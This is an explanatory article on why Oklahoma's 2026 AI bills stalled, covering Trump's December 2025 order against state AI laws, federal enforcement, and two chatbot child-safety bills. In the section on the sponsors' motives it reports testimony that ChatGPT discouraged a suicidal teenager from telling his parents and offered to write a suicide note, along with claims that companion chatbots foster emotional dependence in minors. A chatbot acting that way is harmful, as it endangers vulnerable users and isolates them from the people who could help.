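# Oklahoma's stalled AI regulation after Trump's order against state AI laws

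## Oklahoma's legislature and its AI rules before December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to discourage states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The Oklahoma Legislature opened its yearly session less than two months later, and by the time it adjourned in May 2026, most of its AI bills had failed. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, a public radio reprint of a June 2026 article by the nonprofit newsroom Oklahoma Watch, links the two events in its headline. It is harder to establish whether the order caused the failures, but how the legislature handled AI bills before the order provides part of the answer.

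### How a bill becomes law

Oklahoma has a House of 101 members and a Senate of 48. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, though the idea often comes from an agency, an interest group or a constituent. Members may introduce as many bills as they like, but a House member outside the leadership may, with some exceptions, be principal author of only eight in a session, and any extra ones go to the Rules Committee, according to the *2025 Legislative Primer* (2025) from OK Policy, an Oklahoma think tank. AI bills count toward that limit. Rep. Cody Maynard, a Durant Republican who wrote three of the 2026 AI bills, told Oklahoma Watch, in the article that HPPR carried, that he has to pick his eight "very carefully".

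After a formal first reading, chamber leaders usually refer the bill to a committee. Since 2025, a House bill has gone first to one of 35 policy committees, each with a narrow subject, and then to one of seven oversight committees with a broader remit. A Senate bill goes to one of 16 standing committees, although leaders may send a bill that involves state money to a second one. If the chair puts the bill on the agenda, committee members can amend it or adopt a committee substitute, a new text that replaces the bill as filed. If the chair never does, the bill dies in committee without a vote.

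A bill that clears committee joins the General Order, the list of measures waiting for the floor. The floor vote, or "third reading", requires a majority of all the seats in the chamber, 51 in the House and 25 in the Senate, so an absence has the same effect as a "no". Members sometimes "strike the title", which deliberately makes the bill legally defective so that it cannot become law until both chambers have looked at it again.

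The second chamber then repeats the sequence. If it passes the bill unchanged, the bill goes to the governor. If it amends the bill, the bill returns to the first chamber, where the bill's author can move to accept the amendments and hold a final vote, or reject them and ask for a conference committee of negotiators from both chambers. A majority of each chamber's negotiators must sign the committee's report, and then each chamber must approve it without changes, so a bill that has passed both chambers can still fail at this stage.

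While the legislature is in session, the governor has five days to sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if he does neither. After the legislature adjourns, he has fifteen days, and the bill dies if he hasn't signed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or three-quarters if the bill has an emergency clause.

Under the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Rules for the 60th Oklahoma Legislature (2025-2026)*, when a measure loses a committee vote or a final floor vote, senators may not consider another with the same effect on substantially the same subject for the rest of the two-year legislature unless the Senate's leader allows it. Leaving a bill unheard does not trigger this restriction. It also produces no roll call and often no stated reason, which makes it difficult to work out afterwards why the bill stalled.

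### The 2026 calendar and who held power

The same rules fixed the Senate's dates for the 2026 session well in advance.

| Date | What had to happen by then in the Senate |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | Senators request the drafting of bills |
| 15 January 2026 | Senators introduce bills |
| 2 February | The session opens |
| 5 March | Committees report Senate bills |
| 26 March | The full Senate votes on Senate bills |
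| 23 April | Committees report House bills |
| 7 May | The full Senate votes on House bills |
| 29 May | Latest date for adjournment |

Senators' deadline to request bill drafts fell six days before Trump signed the December order, so they had to make their requests without knowing its final text. The deadline to introduce bills came five weeks after the signing, which left them time to change or drop a bill. The Senate can exempt a bill from any of these deadlines by a two-thirds vote.

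Lawmakers finished early. According to Southwest Ledger's *Senate adjourns 'sine die' Tuesday, ending legislative session* (2026), senators voted 28–17 for a resolution that ended regular work on 7 May and let either chamber return by 14 May if its leaders agreed, partly so that members could override vetoes. The newspaper described months of fighting over Medicaid, education funding and proposed ballot questions, and an effort by the Senate's Republican Freedom Caucus to oust the chamber's leader, Lonnie Paxton. Senators returned on 14 May, when the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026) lists all 48 as present. The early finish probably did little direct harm to House bills awaiting a first Senate vote, since 7 May was already their deadline, but it left less time to settle differences over amended bills.

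Each Oklahoma legislature lasts two years and holds two regular sessions. Bills still pending in the Senate at the end of the first session carry over to the second with the same status, except for those in a conference committee. Nothing carries over after the second session, so an author who wants to revive a 2026 bill has to file it again in the next legislature. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Legislative Deadlines* lists 14 January 2027 as the filing deadline for that legislature and 1 February as its opening day.

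Republicans controlled both chambers. In March 2025 OK Policy counted 81 Republicans and 20 Democrats in the House, under Speaker Kyle Hilbert, and 39 Republicans and eight Democrats in the Senate, with one seat vacant. Passing an ordinary bill took only a simple majority, and Republicans had more than the three-quarters needed to override a veto of an emergency bill. Democrats did not have the votes to block an AI bill that Republicans agreed on, so if a bill stalled, the reasons must lie mostly among Republicans.

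The governor, Kevin Stitt, is also a Republican. He won office in 2018 and 2022, and the state's two-term limit made 2026 his last year.

### Stitt's task force

Stitt was first interested in AI as a tool for state government. His *Executive Order 2023-24* (2023), signed on 25 September, created an eleven-member Task Force on Emerging Technologies under the state's chief information officer, Joe McIntosh, and gave it until the end of the year to report. He asked the task force for principles to guide the state's own use of AI and for a governance framework covering data, model testing, monitoring for bias and security flaws, and human oversight. He also asked it to address workforce training and government efficiency. The preamble mentioned the need to decide how to "consume and/or regulate" the technology, but none of the listed tasks called for rules on private companies. Stitt also told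 every agency head under his authority to pick one employee to become an expert in AI.

The task force's report came out in January 2024. *Governor Stitt Announces Final Recommendations From AI Task Force* (Oklahoma Governor's Office, 2024) lists four goals for business: investment in AI infrastructure, ethical use with transparency and data protection, AI education and retraining, and support for research and start-ups. For state agencies, the task force recommended a chief AI officer, an oversight committee with members from all three branches of government, and three more task forces, on economic development, "digital employees" and recruiting technical talent. *How can Oklahoma address artificial intelligence* (KGOU, 2024) reported that the chief AI officer would advise the governor, other elected officials and agencies on AI policy and adoption.

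Stitt's own comments were about growth and savings. He said Oklahoma could become "the AI capital of the nation" and that AI might replace some public employees. By his figures, government employed 21% of the state's workforce, and the ideal was nearer 13%. He said this almost two years before the December order, so his preference for light regulation of the industry probably didn't come from Washington in 2025.

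Oklahoma legislators had started looking at AI by October 2023. MultiState's *Oklahoma AI Policy Overview*, a policy tracker, lists a bipartisan House study that month and an AI study assigned to the Senate's business committee for the same year.

### What passed and what failed in 2024 and 2025

Since the task force's report of December 2023, Oklahoma's legislature has passed at least two criminal laws that cover AI-made images. MultiState's statement that Oklahoma lawmakers "have yet to adopt policies directly related to artificial intelligence" is therefore out of date. The newest event on its Oklahoma page is the task force's report.

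The first, House Bill 3642, never uses the words "artificial intelligence". According to the full text in AGORA's *Oklahoma H 3642 (Oklahoma Law on Obscenity and Child Pornography)* (2024), it extends the legal definition of child pornography to any sexually explicit depiction of what "appears to be a child", including a computer-generated image of no real child, provided that the depiction is also obscene. Making, sharing or possessing such material can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $25,000. Each image is a separate offence, and a person who knowingly holds 100 or more can face life in prison. Generative AI plainly prompted the bill. KTEN's *Oklahoma legislature passes bill to ban AI-generated child porn* described it as a ban on AI-generated material, and Oklahoma Attorney General Gentner Drummond argued that the law had to stay "at least one step ahead" of predators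 who exploit new technology. The Senate voted 42–0 for the bill on 17 April 2024 and Stitt approved it six days later, according to Open States' *HB 3642*. The law took effect that November.

House Bill 1364, by Rep. Toni Hasenbeck, covers adults as well and explicitly mentions the technology. It added "artificially generated sexual depictions" to the statute on revenge pornography, the sharing of private sexual images without the subject's consent. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill prohibiting nonconsensual sharing of AI-generated sexual images (HB 1364)* (2025) reports that the bill was signed on 5 May 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the amended section, a conviction requires both a lack of consent and that the person sharing the image intended to harass, threaten or harm the person shown, or recklessly disregarded that risk.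 The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Hasenbeck's AI Revenge Porn Bill Signed into Law* (2025) describes the offence as a misdemeanor, while OK Energy Today's *Trump AI Order Could Impact Oklahoma AI Laws* (2025) adds that some cases can be felonies.

Both laws widened an existing sexual offence so that software-made images fell inside it. Bills that tried to do something broader fared worse, and OK Energy Today describes three of them:

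- House Bill 3453 (2024), the Oklahoma Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, would have given residents explicit rights when dealing with AI systems. It passed the House and died in the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- House Bill 1916 (2025), by the Democrat Arturo Alonso-Sandoval, would have sorted AI systems into four levels of risk and banned the worst, such as social scoring. It got no further than its referral to committee.
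- House Bill 1899 (2025), by the Republican Stan May, proposed a general legal framework for AI and also stalled in committee.

A bill covering nonsexual deepfakes met a similar reception. Deepfakes are images or recordings made or altered by software so that a real person seems to say or do something that never happened. Rep. Neil Hays's House Bill 3073 of 2024 would have punished the harmful use of someone's likeness or voice without consent. The House passed it, but the Senate did not advance it. Hays announced in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Hays Refiling Bill to Safeguard Against Deep-Fake Advertising* (2025) that he would try again. The announcement is dated 17 November, about three weeks before the December order.

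Before Trump's order, the Senate had already stopped two AI bills that the House passed in 2024. Two bills are weak evidence of a pattern, but their failure suggests that the order alone may not explain why Oklahoma's AI regulation stalled.

### Newton's bill on candidate deepfakes

The Oklahoma Watch article also cites a failed 2025 bill by Rep. Carl Newton, a Republican from Cherokee, that would have prohibited deepfakes of candidates or parties on the ballot within 90 days of an election. Newton told Oklahoma Watch that he did not want to limit AI's usefulness, but that it "shouldn't be used to hoodwink people". The legislative database BillTrack50 describes a 2024 bill, House Bill 3825, with the same 90-day window and an exception for media that carried a clear disclosure. That bill died in May 2024.

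According to the Oklahoma Watch article, Carl Newton's bill "never even got a committee hearing". The measure that best fits the description is Senate Bill 894, on AI-made media and disclosures, which LegiPlex's *Carl Newton 2025 Regular Session* lists among the bills he sponsored that year. Its author was Bill Coleman, the Senate majority whip, and Ally Seifried, who chaired the Senate's technology committee, joined as a coauthor. Open States' *SB 894* shows that Seifried's committee approved the bill with amendments on 27 February 2025 and struck its title. The bill reached the General Order on 4 March, and the last entry shows Newton signing on as principal House author the next day. If Oklahoma Watch meant this bill, the remark about a hearing is true only of the House, which never received it.

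The Senate's deadline for voting on its own bills passed on 27 March 2025 without a vote on SB 894. The Oklahoma Municipal League's *The Advocate* (2025) reported the next day that more than 180 bills had gone unheard in the Senate. The majority whip was SB 894's author and the committee chair supported it, but no recorded vote or explanation shows why the full Senate did not take it up.

Under the carry-over rule, SB 894 stayed on the General Order, and senators could have taken it up until 26 March 2026. LegiPlex's *Oklahoma Senate Bill SB894* shows no action after 5 March 2025. Trump's order came nine months later and could at most have discouraged senators from reviving the bill, which nobody attempted as far as the record shows.

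## What Trump's December 2025 order threatens and how it has been enforced

By itself, the December order could do no more than discourage lawmakers. State law gives way to the Constitution, acts of Congress, and regulations that federal agencies issue under authority from Congress. An executive order is only a president's instruction to the executive branch. Bullock notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that Trump's order does not purport to displace state law. State AI laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress stepped in, according to the law firm alert ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). In Oklahoma, however, OK Energy Today reported that the order "blocks states from enforcing their own AI regulations".

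Trump issued the order after Congress had twice declined to pass a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and an attempt to add the same moratorium to a defence spending bill also failed, according to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

### What federal officials have to do

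The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials the following tasks.

| Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Secretary | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
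| Commerce Secretary | Issue a notice denying states with such laws part of their broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
| All federal agencies | Assess whether they can attach AI conditions to discretionary grants | No date |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
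| White House advisers on AI and science | Recommend a federal statute to Congress | No date |

The broadband penalty applies only to a state with a law on the Commerce Department's list, and the FCC's deadline does not start until the list is published. The task force can sue over any state AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, even if the law is not on the list.

The order's policy is a single sentence favouring American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump said the list of onerous state laws must include those that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. He singled out one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, sex or another protected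 trait. An Oklahoma legislator with a modest chatbot bill could not have told from the order whether the bill would count as onerous.

The FCC and FTC have little authority to preempt state AI laws. The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and AI isn't one. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption but thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed. The FTC's assignment is based on the theory that a law like Colorado's conflicts with the federal ban on deception by forcing AI companies to deceive their customers. Bullock answers that nothing in the Colorado law appears to require a false output, and that a company could avoid deceiving anyone by telling customers how its system works. An FTC policy statement also generally cannot preempt state law, though companies could cite one in court.

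### Grounds for a lawsuit

Trump suggested two arguments to the task force without ruling out others. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that this limits state laws even where Congress hasn't legislated. This is called the dormant commerce clause. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it purposely discriminates against out-of-state businesses. Opponents of state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

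Bullock doubts this would work against the best-known state AI laws. To win under *Pike*, the government would have to persuade a judge that a safety law does little to make the state's residents safer, a judgement that courts usually leave to legislatures. A law that burdened out-of-state developers and exempted local ones would be much easier to attack.

The second argument is that existing federal regulations override the state law. This argument also looked weak in December 2025, because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. The task force may also sue on any other ground that the Attorney General considers valid, and the Justice Department relied on one such ground in its first case.

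### What Oklahoma stood to lose

Bullock thinks the funding section is the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. Its clearest target is the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. The penalty covers only "non-deployment" money, which states planned to spend on things other than building networks.

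The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the programme, allotted Oklahoma about $797 million in June 2023. Nationally, about half of the fund is left over after construction. S&P Global put deployment spending at roughly $21 billion in March 2026, when the NTIA had approved 50 of 56 state and territory plans. If Oklahoma's money divided the same way, about $400 million was exposed, though the split varies with each state's construction costs. The NTIA had withdrawn its approval for all non-deployment uses in June 2025, so Oklahoma risked losing money it hoped to receive, not money it already held.

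Even so, the threat carried more weight in Oklahoma than in California. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, two commentators whom Bullock quotes, argued during the 2025 moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while rich progressive states can do without it and keep their technology laws. Republican politicians also have more reason to avoid a quarrel with a Republican president. These pressures are the most plausible way the order could have influenced Oklahoma's legislature, but they are only reasons members might have been cautious, not evidence that they were.

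It isn't clear that the government could lawfully withhold the money. Congress set a formula for dividing it and did not make AI policy a condition. In a similar case in November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for adding immigration-enforcement conditions to its grants. But the broadband statute makes the NTIA harder to challenge in court than most agencies. It exempts BEAD decisions from the usual law on agency procedure, and a state that sues under the statute must show corruption, fraud or misconduct. Oklahoma might get around these obstacles by arguing that the NTIA had exceeded its powers. It could still wait years for the money, and that prospect alone might deter a legislature from regulating AI.

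The instruction on other grants is broader and vaguer. Agencies are to consider requiring states not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the grant. Washington sends state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, according to Bullock. Trump did not name specific grants, so no one can reliably estimate Oklahoma's share of the risk. Most of the grants are probably safe, because Congress did not design them to discourage AI regulation.

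### The exceptions

Oklahoma lawmakers took comfort from a short list near the end of the order. Under section 8(b), the recommendation to Congress must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on these subjects:

- "child safety protections";
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms", so the recommendation may still seek to override state permitting rules of that general kind;
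- a state's own "procurement and use of AI";
- "other topics as shall be determined", which leaves the list open.

These exceptions limit only the recommendation. The sections on the task force, the Commerce list and federal grants contain no such exceptions. On the text alone, the Justice Department could sue Oklahoma over a child-safety law, and an agency could try to withhold a grant because of one. ZwillGen's alert therefore overstated the exception by describing child safety as carved out of "federal preemption efforts" generally. Oklahoma also could not enforce the exceptions in court, because under section 9 the order creates no legally enforceable rights for anyone.

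The administration did make broader promises. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said at the signing that it would not challenge state laws on AI and child safety, and later added that it would not go after "every State AI law", OK Energy Today reported. There was political reason to believe him, since child-safety groups have influence in both parties and earlier Republican preemption proposals had usually made some concession to them. But the order does not define "child safety", and states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes so that they focus on children. Legislators who relied on Sacks's promise therefore depended on the administration's discretion.

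A draft of the order had leaked by 20 November 2025, when Bullock published a first analysis. The draft was nearly identical in substance to the final version but did not mention child safety. Before their deadline for requesting bills, Oklahoma senators could have known about the threat to sue and to withhold money, but not about the written exception for child safety.

The early reaction in Oklahoma was mixed. Rep. Daniel Pae, a Lawton Republican, said that the order "would essentially pre-empt our ability to govern in this space" and that he profoundly disagreed with it, according to Ponca City Now's *Trump's AI executive order sparks state-federal questions over regulation authority*. Pae called the states laboratories of democracy and said lawmakers would wait to see how Washington enforced the order. Hart Brown, who runs the AI practice at the communications agency Saxum, described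 the order's mechanism more accurately, saying that states could still legislate but the federal government might then sue. Brown worried about a "start-stop environment" in which businesses could not tell whether a rule would last. He also thought Oklahoma could attract AI companies with the right rules of its own, which supports careful regulation as much as no regulation.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

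The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for publishing its evaluation. It had still not published it by May, according to a newsletter from the law firm Jenner & Block (2026), and there is no sign that it has published a list since. Without that list, no state meets the order's test for losing broadband money.

The Justice Department's first intervention against state AI regulation came in Colorado, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the state's algorithmic discrimination law before it took effect on 30 June. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had asked to join the case. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups, while exempting discrimination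 meant to advance "diversity". Trump had not spelled out this claim in the order, and the department did not immediately tell Axios whether the case was part of the work under it.

Within days, a magistrate judge barred penalties for any violation committed up to two weeks after a ruling on the injunction xAI planned to request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado did not contest this, and its Democratic attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The state then repealed the law and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*. The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but Colorado had already delayed the law twice, and the governor who signed it had come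 to criticize it.

In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication of enforcing the order by going to court against a state's AI law or by withholding money (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). The story appeared seven weeks after the Colorado intervention, so its statement about lawsuits is accurate only if it refers to cases that the government starts itself or openly attributes to the order. Its statement about money holds up better, as there is no report up to December 2026 of a state losing a grant under the order.

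In August, the department entered a second case by filing a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties. The filing supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). This case was closer to Oklahoma's legislation than the Colorado case was, but Minnesota's ban targets the technology, while Oklahoma's House Bill 1364 punishes people who share fake sexual images, so a challenge to one does not imply a challenge to the other. The White House had told the Associated Press that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, and the Minnesota filing makes that assurance look less dependable for laws on sexual images.

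The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, almost four months late, and took comments until the end of the month. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC proposed to pursue companies that steer their AI systems' answers toward ideological or other aims without disclosing it. News From The States reported that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

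The proposal offers little help against state laws. Moriarty, a critic of the order who advised the FTC's chair under President Biden, notes that the proposal has federal law override a state law "to the extent" of a conflict but doesn't establish that any state law conflicts. A company subject to the original Colorado law could have obeyed both that law and federal law by disclosing what it was doing. Colorado had replaced that law by July.

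### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws by statute, which the order cannot do. In the first half of 2026, the White House released a "national policy framework" urging Congress to override state AI laws that clash with its approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. Trump signed a separate executive order on 2 June, but it deals with cybersecurity and voluntary government access to advanced models before their release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) lists directives from that order, none of which concerns state AI laws.

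Two days later, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would preempt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, large developers would have to publish risk-management plans, report safety incidents and submit to independent checks. States would keep their general laws and, more importantly for Oklahoma, their laws on how people use and deploy AI. Oklahoma's two criminal laws on AI-made sexual images would therefore probably survive, as would many rules for chatbot companies, as long as those rules did not dictate how developers build the underlying model.

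Obernolte and Trahan released the draft for comment without formally introducing it. A House Democratic commission on AI refused to support it as written. The Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted broader preemption and feared that the draft did too little to protect innovation. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

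By September, senators were negotiating a different bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters account cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of other bills to regulate or promote the industry, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. There is no report of a preemption bill becoming law by early December 2026. Bills still pending will die when this Congress ends in January 2027, a few weeks before Oklahoma's next legislative session begins.

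## January to May 2026: the bills on chatbots and children

The December order posed comparatively little threat to two Oklahoma bills on chatbots and children, because the White House had said it would leave state child-safety laws alone. Sen. Warren Hamilton, a Republican, wrote Senate Bill 1521 (SB 1521), and Rep. Cody Maynard wrote House Bill 3544 (HB 3544). Hamilton's text dates from 12 January 2026 and Maynard's from 14 January, about a month after Trump signed the order. No legislator voted against either bill in any recorded vote, yet both died in the Senate.

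The dates and votes below come from a legislation tracker, in PRIA's *Oklahoma SB 1521* (2026) and PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3544* (2026).

| Stage | SB 1521 (Hamilton) | HB 3544 (Maynard) |
|---|---|---|
| Committees in the first chamber | Senate technology committee, 19 February | House civil judiciary committee, 7–0, 19 February; House judiciary oversight committee, 13–0, 26 February |
| Floor of the first chamber | Senate, 43–0, 23 March | House, 96–0, 25 March |
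| Committees in the second chamber | House technology committee, 7–0, 6 April; House commerce oversight committee, 14–0, 14 April | Senate technology committee, 16 April |
| Floor of the second chamber | House, 90–0, 28 April | No vote |
| Last recorded step | Senate reads the House's amendments, 29 April | Bill joins the Senate's General Order, 21 April |

### The deaths that the sponsors cited

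Hamilton said the suicides of several children had prompted SB 1521 when he presented it to the Senate's technology committee in February. The best-known case was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to KGOU's *Bill limiting AI access for minors advances from Senate tech committee*, Raine's father told Congress that the chatbot had discouraged his son from sharing his suicidal thoughts with his parents and offered to write a suicide note. Hamilton also mentioned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after using Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters.

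Maynard made a similar argument without naming anyone. He said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard's Youth AI Protection, Young Entrepreneurs Act Pass First Committees* (2026) that children around the country had harmed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to, and he asked the legislature to be "proactive". The Frontier, an Oklahoma newsroom, reported that he was responding to lawsuits and media reports claiming that companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal or emotional relationship, can make minors emotionally dependent.

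In April, Hamilton added a medical argument, telling senators that research at UC San Francisco had recorded hospitalizations tied to "social companion psychosis", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances ban on AI social companions for minors, citing safety concerns* (2026). Citizen Portal uses AI to summarize videos of public meetings, and its Oklahoma summaries get both sponsors' names wrong in places, so its quotations are less reliable than the official record of votes.

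A handful of deaths can show that a chatbot may respond dangerously to a suicidal teenager, but not how often this happens or how much the chatbot contributed to a particular death. Requiring a chatbot to direct suicidal users to a crisis line imposes little burden and makes sense even if such cases are rare, but barring all minors from a product needs stronger evidence.

The two deaths also involved different kinds of product. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, while Character.AI is much closer to a companion chatbot. By April, HB 3544 covered only companion chatbots, so it would not have applied to ChatGPT.

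Legislative leaders of both parties still supported regulating AI after the December order, KGOU reported, although they agreed that spotty state legislation was not the solution. Julia Kirt, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told KGOU in February that "we're going to have to answer things at the state level" until the federal government acted.

### SB 1521: from age checks to safeguards

Hamilton's original bill prohibited anyone from designing a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it might draw minors into sexually explicit material, according to the Oklahoma Legislature's *Bill Summary* (2026). Under the "reckless disregard" standard, a company could be liable for ignoring a danger it had never intended to create. The bill also barred chatbots from encouraging or coercing suicide, self-injury, or imminent physical or sexual violence, and required companies to make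 people register an account.

The version before the committee required companies to verify users' ages and keep anyone under 18 off companion apps, according to KGOU. It set fines of up to $100,000 per violation and let the attorney general write guidelines for companies. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 19 February and struck its title.

Hamilton then replaced the whole text with a floor substitute, a new version offered to the full chamber. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that he filed it on 16 March. A week later he told the Senate that the committee's version had been "pretty drastic as far as the age restrictions". Citizen Portal's *Senate advances bill to regulate AI ‘social companions’* (2026) reports that the substitute dropped the broad age limits and a requirement to upload photo ID, but kept safeguards for accounts held by minors. Hamilton called it "a small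 step in the right direction". Senators adopted the substitute, restored the title and passed the bill the same day, with five members absent, according to the Oklahoma Senate's journal.

Hamilton said that the new language "has been signed into law in Georgia", but the closest match, Georgia's Senate Bill 540, had not yet become law. Governor Brian Kemp signed it later that spring, and the state Senate's majority leader announced the signing on 15 May in the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). The Georgia bill and the rewritten SB 1521 share the same main parts: disclosures by chatbot operators, protections for "minor account holders", and enforcement by the attorney general. Georgia's text is therefore a good guide to Hamilton's approach, though Oklahoma's wording and penalties may have differed.

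The version that Georgia's senators passed, in the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026), covers any "conversational AI service" that is open to the public and mainly simulates human conversation. It exempts tools for developers, researchers and businesses, chatbots limited to a narrow topic, and voice assistants on consumer devices. An operator must:

- tell minors that they are talking to AI, either with a constant notice or at the start of each session and at least every three hours;
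- avoid giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged;
- take reasonable measures to stop the service from showing minors sexual images, suggesting that they engage in sexual conduct, or simulating romance or emotional dependence with them;
- give parents tools to manage a child's privacy and account settings;
- have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, including reasonable efforts to refer them to crisis services.

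Operators have to verify age only when a service could produce sexually explicit material. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, compared with $100,000 in Hamilton's committee version. Hamilton first tried to keep children off certain chatbots, whereas the Georgia approach allows children to use them and regulates how they interact with children.

### HB 3544: a ban on companion chatbots for minors

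Maynard's bill also started out broader. According to The Frontier, it would have banned offering minors companion chatbots or "human-like chatbots" and required reasonable age verification to enforce the ban. Therapists and clinicians could still have used such systems with minors under professional supervision, and companies could have offered minors a version without the human-like features. Besides civil penalties, the broader version would have let people sue for $100 to $750 without waiting for the attorney general to act.

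The House rewrote the bill in committee and again on the floor before passing it on 25 March. The later text applies only to a "social AI companion", a system whose core function is to simulate sustained interpersonal, emotional or romantic interaction. According to the summary in BillTrack50's *OK HB3544* (2026), the definition leaves out customer-service bots, general virtual assistants, search engines and anything not marketed primarily for companionship.

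The duties apply to the "deployer", meaning whoever operates a companion chatbot or makes it available to users. App stores and internet providers that only host or transmit one don't count. A deployer must not knowingly make a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 and must take reasonable steps to keep minors from using it, though adults still may. The deployer must also have a protocol for directing users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

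A violation could have cost a deployer up to $2,500, or up to $7,500 if intentional. The attorney general would have enforced the law and written the detailed rules. BillTrack50's summary mentions no private right to sue, so enforcement would have depended largely on the attorney general's willingness to bring cases. The law would have taken effect on 1 November 2026.

The bill drew support from both parties. Arturo Alonso-Sandoval, the Democrat whose broader AI bill had stalled in 2025, signed on as a coauthor the day after the House passed it. Hamilton presented it to the Senate's technology committee on 16 April. When asked whether a parent could consent to a child's use, he said this "is not an option with this bill". He also said he had not personally asked the attorney general's office whether the law would be enforceable. The committee still approved the bill 8–0, striking its title.

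Another bill, Sen. Ally Seifried's Senate Bill 885, would have restricted minors' use of chatbots without parental consent. It had carried over from 2025 and was waiting for a Senate floor vote in February, KGOU reported.

### One teenager, two chatbots

When SB 1521 reached a House committee on 6 April, Alonso-Sandoval asked how it would work alongside HB 3544. Maynard answered that HB 3544 covered only companion chatbots and "basically says that minors are not allowed on those systems at all", according to Citizen Portal's *Rep. Mader presents bill to require AI systems to disclose to minors* (2026). SB 1521 covered general-purpose systems and let minors use them if companies built in reasonable safeguards.

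Suppose a 15-year-old in Tulsa who uses a general chatbot for homework tells it that she wants to die. SB 1521 would apply, but the later version of HB 3544 would not, because it excludes general assistants. If Oklahoma's text followed Georgia's, the company would have to remind her that she was talking to software and make reasonable efforts to refer her to a crisis service. Her parents would have tools to manage her account, and she could keep using the chatbot for homework.

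Under HB 3544, the deployer of an app sold as a virtual boyfriend could not knowingly let a 15-year-old use it, even if her parents approved. A deployer that did so would risk a penalty. If she lied about her age and got past reasonable checks, the deployer probably would not have broken the law, since the ban covers only deployers that know they are serving a minor. Her protection would depend on what the attorney general accepted as "reasonable steps".

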